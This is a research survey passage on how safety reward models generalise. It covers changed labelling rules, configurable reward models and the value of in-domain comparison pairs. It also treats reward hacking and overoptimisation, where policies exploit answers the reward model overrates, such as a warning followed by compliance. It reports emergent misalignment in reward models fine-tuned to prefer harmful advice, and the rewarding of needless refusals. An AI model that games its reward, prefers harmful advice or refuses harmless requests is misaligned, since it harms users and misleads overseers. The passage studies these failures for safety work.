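The size of the loss is easy to estimate. Let a be the pairwise accuracy under the old rule and q the share of pairs that the new rule reverses. If the reward model's mistakes are equally common in reversed and unreversed pairs, its new accuracy is

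a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

If a reward model is 90% accurate under the old labelling rule (a = 90%) and the new rule reverses 20% of the labels (q = 20%), its accuracy falls to 74%. If the new rule reverses 60%, accuracy falls to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Models that were most accurate under the old rule lose the most accuracy because they reproduce that rule most closely.

One solution is to include the rules in the input. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reads a written list of safety rules along with the prompt and answer. But if the rules barely change during training, the model can predict most labels without using them.

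Jiang and colleagues therefore varied the rules while keeping the conversations the same. For each conversation, they had a language model write one rule that would make the answer unsafe and another that would make it safe. They then added and removed rules at random and changed the label to match. This produced about 260,000 examples in which the same text could be safe under one list of rules and unsafe under another. They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of individual rules and trained the model to give a conversation a higher safety score under the lenient version.

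The table gives the model's F1 scores, multiplied by 100, as a classifier of unsafe answers. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix were among the training sources, while CoSApien and DynaBench apply rules that were not in the training data.

| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 83.9 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before this training | 76.2 | 91.2 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
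| Configurable model, without new-rule examples | 91.0 | 95.3 | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Full configurable model | 91.1 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 75.8 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the new-rule examples. Adding them made no real difference on the familiar datasets but raised F1 by 13.1 points on CoSApien and 6.6 on DynaBench. The added examples contained no new conversations, so the gain must come from the rules and labels. The full model did have more training examples, but volume alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because it should also have helped on the familiar datasets.

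Without the new-rule examples, safety training made the model slightly worse on DynaBench than it was before (69.2 against 73.4). The model may have learned a standard notion of harm from fixed rules and then applied it regardless of the rules it was given. LlamaGuard's score fell much further, from 95.0 to 13.1, but that drop is harder to interpret because DynaBench's conversations are also unusual and less often harmful by everyday standards, so both the text and the rules are unfamiliar. Both new-rule tests are small, with 200 prompts in CoSApien and 543 examples in DynaBench.

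Jiang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the labelling rule in an experiment on BeaverTails answers that each broke exactly one rule. With the full list of rules in the input, the model flagged 84.3% of the answers. When they deleted the relevant rule, it still flagged about 72%, although no remaining rule prohibited them. When they replaced the rule with one that expressly allowed the content, the share fell to about 14%. Explicit permission mostly overrode what the model had learned in training, but a developer who relaxes a policy only by deleting a rule may see little change.

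*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether ordinary reward models follow a preference the user states in the prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, and each answer has its own prompt for which it is the best choice, so the correct ranking changes with the prompt while the answers stay the same. In one item, all four answers define armed robbery. A formal, terse answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, longer one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

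Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and model-based judges. The highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% when choosing the best of four answers. The benchmark has a safety category, but all its questions are harmless, it excludes refusals, and its answers differ in style. The most accurate reward model reached only 73.2% on pairs in that category. These results are evidence of weak attention to stated criteria in general, but they don't test safety rules.

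The same benchmark suggests that prompt wording matters more than the translation experiment implied. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt with the same meaning. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers identically for all three versions only 58% of the time. But swapping two nearly equal answers counts as an inconsistency, so many of the inconsistencies may be minor.

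### Harmful preferences that spread to other subjects

Training a reward model on a narrow subject can also change its scores far outside that subject. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a similar effect in chatbots in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. Puri and Prakash looked for emergent misalignment in reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026).

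Puri and Prakash started with two strong public reward models from Skywork, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, each already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They then trained each model on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer recommends seeing a doctor that day, and the harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

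The two answers in each pair were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded, so the reward models could not use length or cautious wording to choose between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 the test pairs, so recognising one generator's style would not explain success on the test. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred.

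The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score, in percent.

| Test pairs | Original | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in eight fields | 0.0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Relationship advice only | 0.0 | 2.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 36.9 |

The eight fields include the one used for training. Leaving it out hardly changes the result, which is then 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The harmful answer won in most pairs in every new field, from law to home repairs. The Qwen-based reward model gave similar results.

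The control is a better baseline than the original reward model because it shows what narrow training does when the labels aren't harmful. Control training raised the preference for harmful answers from zero to 9.5%, and to 22.2% on medical questions. It also cut the sound answer's average reward lead from 37.1 points to 3.0. The politer answers were also longer and more cautiously worded, so the control differs from the harmful training in more than politeness, but most of the effect clearly comes from the harmful labels.

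Puri and Prakash traced the change to how the reward model computes its score. The model represents each answer as a vector, and the score depends on the angle between that vector and a fixed direction. In the original Llama-based model, the vectors for sound and harmful answers to the same prompt were about 28 degrees apart. All three kinds of narrow training reduced this to about 4 degrees. At that distance, a small further rotation was enough to make the harmful answers score higher than the sound ones, and this happened only with the harmful labels.

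After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had already shrunk by about 70%, but the harmful answer still scored lower in more than 90% of pairs. It is unclear whether the narrowing was necessary for the later reversal.

The spread was much weaker when the type of question changed. Puri and Prakash wrote 800 pairs for eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used. After financial training, the harmful answer won in 90% of pairs for a question about a husband and 68% for one about making a quick buck, but only 3% for one about historical figures. The first two questions are closer to ordinary requests for advice.

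A standard benchmark showed much less damage. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training. A developer who checked only this benchmark would see a moderately weaker reward model and miss that it preferred harmful advice in most everyday cases. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

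Medical examples changed the scores for legal and financial advice almost as much as for medical advice, so reward models can learn about more than the subjects in their training data. But the eight fields had a lot in common. All the test pairs were requests for personal advice, the same process generated their prompts, and the harm was always bad advice that sounded plausible. Much of the domain, as defined here, therefore stayed the same when the subject changed.

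The experiment also started from reward models that ranked every test pair correctly. They already distinguished sound advice from harmful advice in all eight fields, so the 1,000 pairs only had to reverse that preference. Teaching a new distinction may require much broader data. New subjects can still cause trouble, as when one safety classifier's accuracy fell sharply after copyright was left out of its training data. Even so, a reward model that already handles advice well may need less new data for another field of advice than for a new kind of conversation or a new labelling rule.

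## Why a few relevant comparisons can outweigh many others

What a reward model can learn from a preference pair depends on how the two answers differ. If nearly all the training pairs contrast rude answers with polite ones, the model mostly learns how much tone matters. It learns little about how a refusal compares with a warning followed by harmful instructions, and more pairs of the same kind would teach it this only slowly.

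### How much information a pair adds

The calculation is simplest for a linear reward model. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of these features. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum, which is like training a reward model with every layer frozen except the last.

For each training pair, let d be the list of differences between the two answers' features, and p the probability that the first answer wins under the Bradley–Terry model. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the total information about the weights as

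I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

This is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine unknown quantities. The term d dᵀ is a table of products of the feature differences, so a pair adds no information about a feature on which its two answers are equal. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when both answers are equally likely to win, and falls to about 0.01 when one answer wins 99% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare such a one-sided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

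With enough pairs, I⁻¹ gives the variances and covariances of the errors in the learned weights. For a target pair with feature differences t, the standard error of the predicted score difference is √(tᵀ I⁻¹ t). This error stays large if the training pairs contain little information in the direction of t, however many there are.

Suppose a reward model has two features, tone and harmful detail. The answers in each old pair differ by ±1 on tone and ±0.1 on harmful detail, while those in each in-domain pair differ by ±0.1 on tone and ±1 on harmful detail. The signs are independent, and p is 1/2 for every pair. Each old pair then adds 1/4 × 0.1² = 0.0025 units of information about the weight on harmful detail, and each in-domain pair adds 1/4 × 1² = 0.25. So 1,000 in-domain pairs provide as much information about that weight as 100,000 old pairs, 250 units.

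| Training data | Information about the harmful-detail weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 old pairs | 250 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 1,000 more old pairs | 252.5 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 1,000 in-domain pairs | 500 | 0.045 |

If the true score difference on a target pair is 0.05, adding the in-domain pairs cuts the chance of ranking it wrongly from about 21% to 13%, while adding the same number of old pairs leaves that chance at 21%.

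One in-domain pair is worth 100 old pairs because its responses differ ten times as much in harmful detail, and a pair's value grows with the square of that difference. If the old pairs differed by 0.5 on that feature, each in-domain pair would be worth only four of them. The benefit also shrinks as in-domain pairs accumulate. Another 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.037.

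Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a formal bound for a limited number of pairs. Let n be the number of training pairs, S the average of d dᵀ over them, k the number of features and e the error in the weights. In its simplest form, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(eᵀ S e) ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

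where C depends on the possible sizes of the features and weights. The left side gives little weight to errors in directions where the training pairs barely differ. Bounding the error on a particular target pair therefore requires multiplying the right side by √(tᵀ S⁻¹ t). With only old pairs in the invented example, this factor is 10 for an in-domain pair and 1.4 for an old one. Making up for that sevenfold difference would take about 50 times as many old pairs. For collecting new comparisons, Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for the pairs with the largest factor, because past data cover them worst.

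Real reward models have thousands of features, and training usually changes the features themselves, so these formulas are approximations. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, tested the idea on real data. They trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested every version on UltraFeedback. They also measured "connectivity", which is low if two candidate reward models can nearly agree on the training pairs while disagreeing on the test data. The margin measures how far apart the learned scores are.

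| Trained on | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0 |

All four training sets were the same size, so volume can't explain the differences. In-domain training did better by 3.8 to 8.2 points, and the two safety datasets, which had the lowest connectivity, did worst. But connectivity alone doesn't predict the order. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's win over Stanford Human Preferences to its larger margin, though four datasets are too few to test a two-factor explanation. A separate reward model relabelled the test pairs, so differences in labelling rules may also have contributed.

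*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly recommends that datasets recording the best of several answers devote a larger share of their training comparisons to the answers that the reward model will have to tell apart in the target domain.

### Why more source data can't remove a bias

In the example above, old pairs were an inefficient way to learn the right weights. If a shortcut predicts the label in the source but not in the target, however, more source data strengthens the reward model's reliance on that shortcut.

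In another invented example, a reward model's only feature is whether an answer contains a warning. Among pairs where just one answer has a warning, that answer is the safer one in 90% of source pairs but only 40% of target pairs. A reward model trained on the source pairs will favour warnings, so it will be right on 40% of the target pairs. Increasing the number of source pairs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of its estimate of the 90% figure from 3 points to 0.3, but accuracy on the target pairs stays at 40%.

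A few in-domain pairs wouldn't help here either. The developer would need more than four target pairs per source pair to reverse the preference for warnings, because only then would warnings lose more than half of the combined comparisons.

A few target pairs can correct the rule only if the reward model has a better feature available. Suppose it also has a feature for harmful instructions, and in every source pair the safer answer contains a warning and lacks such instructions. Because the two features always change together, the reward model can't learn from the source pairs which one matters. It can learn this from a target pair in which the harmful answer carries the warning. Large language models have many features, so this case may be common. That would fit Clymer and colleagues' finding that a few target examples were often, though not always, enough to change the rule a reward model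 learned.

Pukdee and colleagues proved a general version of the bias argument. Bradley–Terry training fits scores so that the predicted preference probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, averaged over the pairs that people or AI judges compared. If no available scoring rule fits all the data, adding source pairs moves the model toward the best compromise for the source, which may be a poor fit for the target.

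They also simulated the effect of a rule that the model can't represent. Raising the number of pairs from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model could represent the rule. When it couldn't, the error fell from 10.2 points but was still 6.6.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons of feeding attempts ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always meant moving it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the backward movement, even when it took the spoon behind the person's head. A robot trained with this reward succeeded in 60%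 of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained with the true reward. More comparisons of similar attempts would have contained the same coincidence.

### Weighting source data against target data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error that a classifier can make on a new domain. A reward model acts as a classifier when it picks the safer answer in a pair, and its error is then 100% minus its pairwise accuracy. Leaving out a term that shrinks as unlabelled examples accumulate, the bound is

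target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

The distance depends on the type of classifier. Two classifiers of that type may disagree on a larger share of examples in the source data than in the target data, or the reverse, and the distance is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

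If the source error is 10%, half the distance is 15 points and λ is 5 points, the target error is at most 30%. Perfect accuracy on the source would reduce this limit only to 20%.

Conflicting labelling rules increase λ. Suppose the source and target contain identical pairs, but the target's rule reverses 20% of the labels. The distance between them is zero, but λ is at least 20% because any ranking gets each reversed pair wrong under one of the two rules. A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled text but needs target labels to detect such a conflict.

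Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to combine a large source dataset with a small target dataset. They considered classifiers trained to minimise

α × target error + (1 − α) × source error

and looked for the α that gives the lowest bound. It depends on the amount of data, the complexity of the classifier k (about the number of features, for a linear one) and the total difference D, which is roughly half the distance plus λ. Once there are k/D² target examples, the best α is 1, so the classifier should ignore the source data entirely. Beyond that point, the bias from the source data outweighs any reduction in random error.

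In their illustration, they set k to 1,601 and D, the difference between the domains, to 0.715, which makes the threshold about 3,130 target examples. Above that threshold, source data isn't worth using, however much is available. With 1,000 target examples and 100,000 source examples, their formula gives the target data 7.7% of the total weight, so each target example counts about eight times as much as a source example. Halving D would quadruple the threshold to about 12,500.

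They tested the approach on product reviews, with clothing as the target. The α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low error in practice. However, the bound was useless for predicting accuracy with some sources. For book and DVD reviews, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed an error worse than guessing. The figure of 3,130 also doesn't apply to safety data, because k is hard to define for a language model with billions of weights.

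The rule about ignoring source data can also be too strict, because it comes from an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may behave differently. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found that when target data are scarce, a little outside data can lower the target error, while a lot raises it again. Small additions reduce random error, but as more data are added, their bias starts to dominate. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from cats and added rotated images. At rotations of 60 and 135 degrees, 20 rotated images for every normal one gave a higher error than fewer did. They also showed that the Ben-David bound doesn't capture this pattern. When they knew which examples came from outside, weighting those examples suitably let the error keep falling as more were added.

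### When in-domain pairs add little

The advantage of in-domain pairs disappears if the source pairs already vary in the features that matter. If the source pairs in the tone example differed by 1 on both features, 100,000 of them would give a standard error of 0.0063 for each weight. Adding 1,000 in-domain pairs would reduce the standard error of the harmful-detail weight by only about half a percent.

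Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) argue in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* that bounds based on distance are often too pessimistic about source data. In one of their examples, a classifier must find a cut-off at 0.5. The target examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the source examples between 0 and 2. Half of the source examples fall within the target's range, so the classifier finds the cut-off about half as fast with source data as with target data. Yet from the distance between the domains, one would wrongly conclude that a target error of up to 25% may remain however much source data there is.

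Source data can be better than target data, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call "super-transfer". This happens if more of the source examples lie near the cut-off, or if their labels are cleaner. Super-transfer may explain why RAIL-trained reward models beat PKU-trained ones on PKU's own test, though Le and colleagues did not examine the cause. Hanneke and Kpotufe also proved that using only the more informative of the two datasets gives the best possible rate of learning, apart from a constant factor. Their main analysis assumes that the same classifier is best in both domains, so it doesn't cover cases where the domains' labelling rules conflict.

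Source data often help, but with diminishing returns. According to *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019), n source examples are worth roughly n^((2β + k)/(2γβ + k)) target examples. Here k is the number of features, β describes how smoothly the label probabilities change with them, and γ describes how much weaker the source's signal is near the cut-off (1 means equally strong). If k = 2, β = 1 and γ = 2, then 100,000 source examples are worth about 2,150 target examples, and another 100,000 add only about 1,270. In simulations from *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2020), when the source and target were far apart, extra source examples eventually stopped helping, while extra target examples kept reducing the error.

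Noisy labels also reduce the value of in-domain pairs. Flipping a share ε of the labels at random multiplies the effect of the score difference on the observed label by 1 − 2ε, and information depends on the square of this effect. For a pair with p = 1/2, flipping 20% of labels therefore leaves 0.6² = 36% of the information, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many pairs for the same precision. Clearer pairs lose more information, with only about 17% left at p = 0.9.

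Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found a matching effect for DPO. When a fraction ε of labels is flipped, their error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). At 20% flipped, the factor is 1.67, the same increase that a drop to 36% of the information implies. Their method corrects for the flips but assumes the developer knows how common they are.

In the tone example, flipping 20% of the labels on 1,000 in-domain pairs would cut the information they add from 250 units to 90, still far more than the 2.5 units from 1,000 clean old pairs. But if a clean in-domain pair were only twice as informative as a clean old pair, the same noise would make it less informative than the old pair.

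A label can differ from the "true" ranking without being a flip of this kind. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones because the Bradley–Terry model makes close comparisons uncertain. The factor p(1 − p) already accounts for that uncertainty. Consistent labelling errors are more harmful than either kind of random noise. If the labellers always prefer needless refusals, collecting more of their in-domain labels will strengthen that preference in the reward model.

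In-domain pairs can also go out of date as reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in the policy's average score by

M × √(mean squared score error on the reward model's training distribution)

The multiplier M is 1 if the policy's prompts and answers follow the same distribution as the reward model's training data, and it grows as the two distributions diverge. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of the training data but 50% of the policy's output. Then M² = 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99, so M is about 5. If the training data contain no answers of that kind, the bound doesn't apply.

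Tang and colleagues split M into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. Collecting prompts from the target reduces only the prompt factor. If another model wrote the answers, the answer factor can remain large, and it can grow again with each further round of training.

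## What goes wrong when the safety score is used for training

A test measures how often a reward model is wrong overall, but training favours the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. An error that affects very few test pairs can therefore affect a large share of a trained chatbot's answers.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 64 answers to each prompt and a safety reward model picks the one with the highest score. One answer in 100 is unsafe but scores above every safe answer, perhaps because it opens with a warning and then complies. The reward model ranks everything else correctly. The chance that none of the 64 answers is one of these is 0.99^64, or about 53%, so the chatbot gives an unsafe answer to the other 47% of prompts.

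Pairwise accuracy hardly reflects the problem. A random pair of this chatbot's answers contains exactly one overrated answer about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the reward model would still be 98% accurate. Generating more answers makes the result worse:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts that get an unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

This assumes that overrated answers are equally common for every prompt. If they made up 10% of the answers to one prompt in ten and never appeared elsewhere, the overall rate would still be 1 in 100, but only about 10% of prompts would get an unsafe answer, and those prompts would get one almost every time.

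Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's answer probabilities have changed. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the overrated answers start with 1% of the probability and score 5β above all the others, which are tied, their share rises to 60%.

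Touvron and colleagues set β to 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 chatbots and 0.005 for the larger ones, so a lead of 0.05 or less would have this effect if training reached its optimum. Training normally stops well before then. They trained for 200 to 400 steps and used separate prompts to decide when to stop.

Selection can only choose among answers the chatbot already writes, but reinforcement learning can make very rare answers common, so the chatbot's answers drift away from those in the reward model's training data. This drift is likely to make the reward model's scores less reliable, because reward models seem to be more sensitive to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar prompts.

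### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when raising the reward model's score further makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used 90,000 of its comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model then selected answers from a chatbot or supplied the reward for training it. The prompts were general instructions, not focused on safety.

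As optimisation went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gain in true quality with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- selecting the best of n answers: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a describes the early benefit and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. Under selection, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The KL divergence for selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 64 answers gives a d of about 1.8. Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

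Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

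Random errors in the scores can't easily explain why quality falls. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The noise then makes training less efficient, but choosing higher-scoring answers still raises average quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. In their example, a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers can keep giving them higher scores well after the extra length stops making them better. A safety reward model that has learned a shortcut, such as preferring short answers or answers with warnings, could fail in the same way.

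This experiment defined true quality by the large reward model's scores, so that model's own mistakes didn't count as errors. But human labellers can prefer an answer that only looks safe, and a policy trained on their judgements may learn to produce such answers even if the reward model predicts those judgements perfectly.

Drift can also make the reward model's scores a poor guide to which answer to reinforce, even if none of the scores is badly wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that as training changed the policy, the reward model no longer clearly separated different answers to the same prompt.

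### Rewarding needless refusals

A safety reward model can also overrate refusals. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and 5% of a chatbot's answers refuse because the question sounds violent. If those refusals score above every helpful answer, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers produces a refusal 96% of the time. A test set made up only of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this error, because refusing them is usually right.

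Meta combined its two reward models for Llama 2 in a way that could let through both unsafe answers and needless refusals. For prompts Meta had tagged as likely to draw unsafe answers, only the safety score counted. For all other prompts, the helpfulness score counted unless the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test, this cut-off caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Any unsafe answers it missed on untagged prompts were scored only for helpfulness. If a harmless prompt was tagged by mistake, the reward would not favour a helpful answer over a needless refusal.

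Touvron and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data in fine-tuning from none to about 100,000 examples, while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples. As safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the chatbot refused more harmless requests. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts and a much higher share of 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

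That experiment changed the chatbot's fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show that the safety reward model caused the refusals. But the helpfulness score stayed level even as needless refusals became more common, which shows that an average reward score can miss them.

Adding some helpfulness data to a safety reward model's training may reduce the problem. Meta made helpfulness comparisons 10% of its safety reward model's training mix and found that this especially helped with ranking pairs of safe answers, which made up 47% of Meta's safety comparisons.

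### New comparisons as the policy changes

The most direct remedy for drift is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Anthropic did this in 2022, partly because its reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data.

Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chatbot with reinforcement learning. Before each round of tuning, it gathered comparisons on answers from the latest version. Touvron and colleagues write that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is never exposed to the new kinds of answers. Meta eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for safety and helpfulness combined.

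To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the chatbots with a separate reward model trained on a range of public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the regular updates may have helped. But Meta didn't report a version of Llama 2 trained without fresh comparisons. Each weekly batch also made the training set larger, so we can't separate the benefit of newer answers from that of more data.

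Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much fresh data should help. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true gain increases by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Under the formula, the policy can also move k times as far before quality peaks. Both predictions assume that a and b stay the same in every round.

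*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds on a small scale. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled comparisons between the answers, and these comparisons were used to train a new reward model.

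With the first reward model, true quality collapsed to below its starting level once the policy had moved far enough. By the fourth round, this no longer happened at the same distance, even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first model. The newer answers must therefore have helped independently of the amount of data, though Wolf and colleagues repeated this version only four times.

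However, pooling comparisons from all four rounds worked better than using only the newest, as expected with four times as much data. Even at equal size, a mixed sample of 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds did slightly better than the newest 1,000. In these tests the policy restarted from its original state every round, so the reward model had to score early kinds of answers as well as later ones. The older comparisons were probably still in-domain for part of the training.

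Meta had a related problem when choosing answers for fine-tuning Llama 2. The third version, tuned only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

Starting each round from the latest policy was risky in the simulation because once a policy had overoptimised, later rounds of ordinary training failed to repair it, even with newer reward models. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable but lost the progress from earlier rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

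New labels may not always be necessary. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from the changed policy without labelling them. Before each training step on the old comparisons, they temporarily adjusted the reward model to spread its scores for the new answers further apart. This gives more weight to old comparisons that also help tell the new answers apart. However, the method favours any difference in score, even if the less safe answer scores higher.

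They tested the method on Anthropic Harmless with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and human judges compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Round | New answer better (%) | Tie (%) | New answer worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| 2 | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| 3 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 68 | 27 | 5 |

In the fourth round, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, so the method appears to have a limit. The third-round model won 58% of comparisons against a model trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 18%, with the rest tied. Some of that lead may be due to the extra rounds of training.

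### Matching the reward model to the policy

Reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers from the language model they were built on. *RewardBench 2* tested this with eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. The difference remained when the paper grouped the reward models by training data.

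This lean matters when a reward model compares different chatbots, but less in reinforcement learning, where every answer comes from the same policy.

Yet the choice of starting model made a large difference to reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chatbot that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The table below shows five of the results. Its last two columns are average scores on different sets of general tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

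| Reward model's starting point | Training comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

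The policy scored 54.1 before reinforcement learning. Training with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score raised this by only 0.4 points, while training with the lowest-scoring one in the table raised it by 6.1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model, so even a difference in later training seems to have mattered.

It also helped if the reward model had trained on the Tulu data, which supplied the policy's training prompts. Among reward models that shared the policy's starting point, those trained only on Skywork's comparisons produced policies scoring 57.0 and 58.5. Those trained on Tulu data produced policies scoring between 59.5 and 60.7, excluding three deliberately poor reward models.

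Very low accuracy still hurt the policy. One reward model trained on reversed labels scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. But among the nine well-matched reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7, higher accuracy brought almost no benefit.

The benchmark was much better at predicting how well reward models select answers. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answer each model picked from 16. The Llama-based reward models did best at this, although Tulu 3 8B SFT had written all the answers. A reward model that is good at selecting a policy's answers can therefore be a poor choice for training that policy, though the experiments don't establish why.

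### Why higher accuracy need not give a better policy

This may be partly because reinforcement learning depends on the size of score differences, which pairwise accuracy ignores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using reward variance, which measures how widely scores spread across the answers a policy is likely to give to one prompt.

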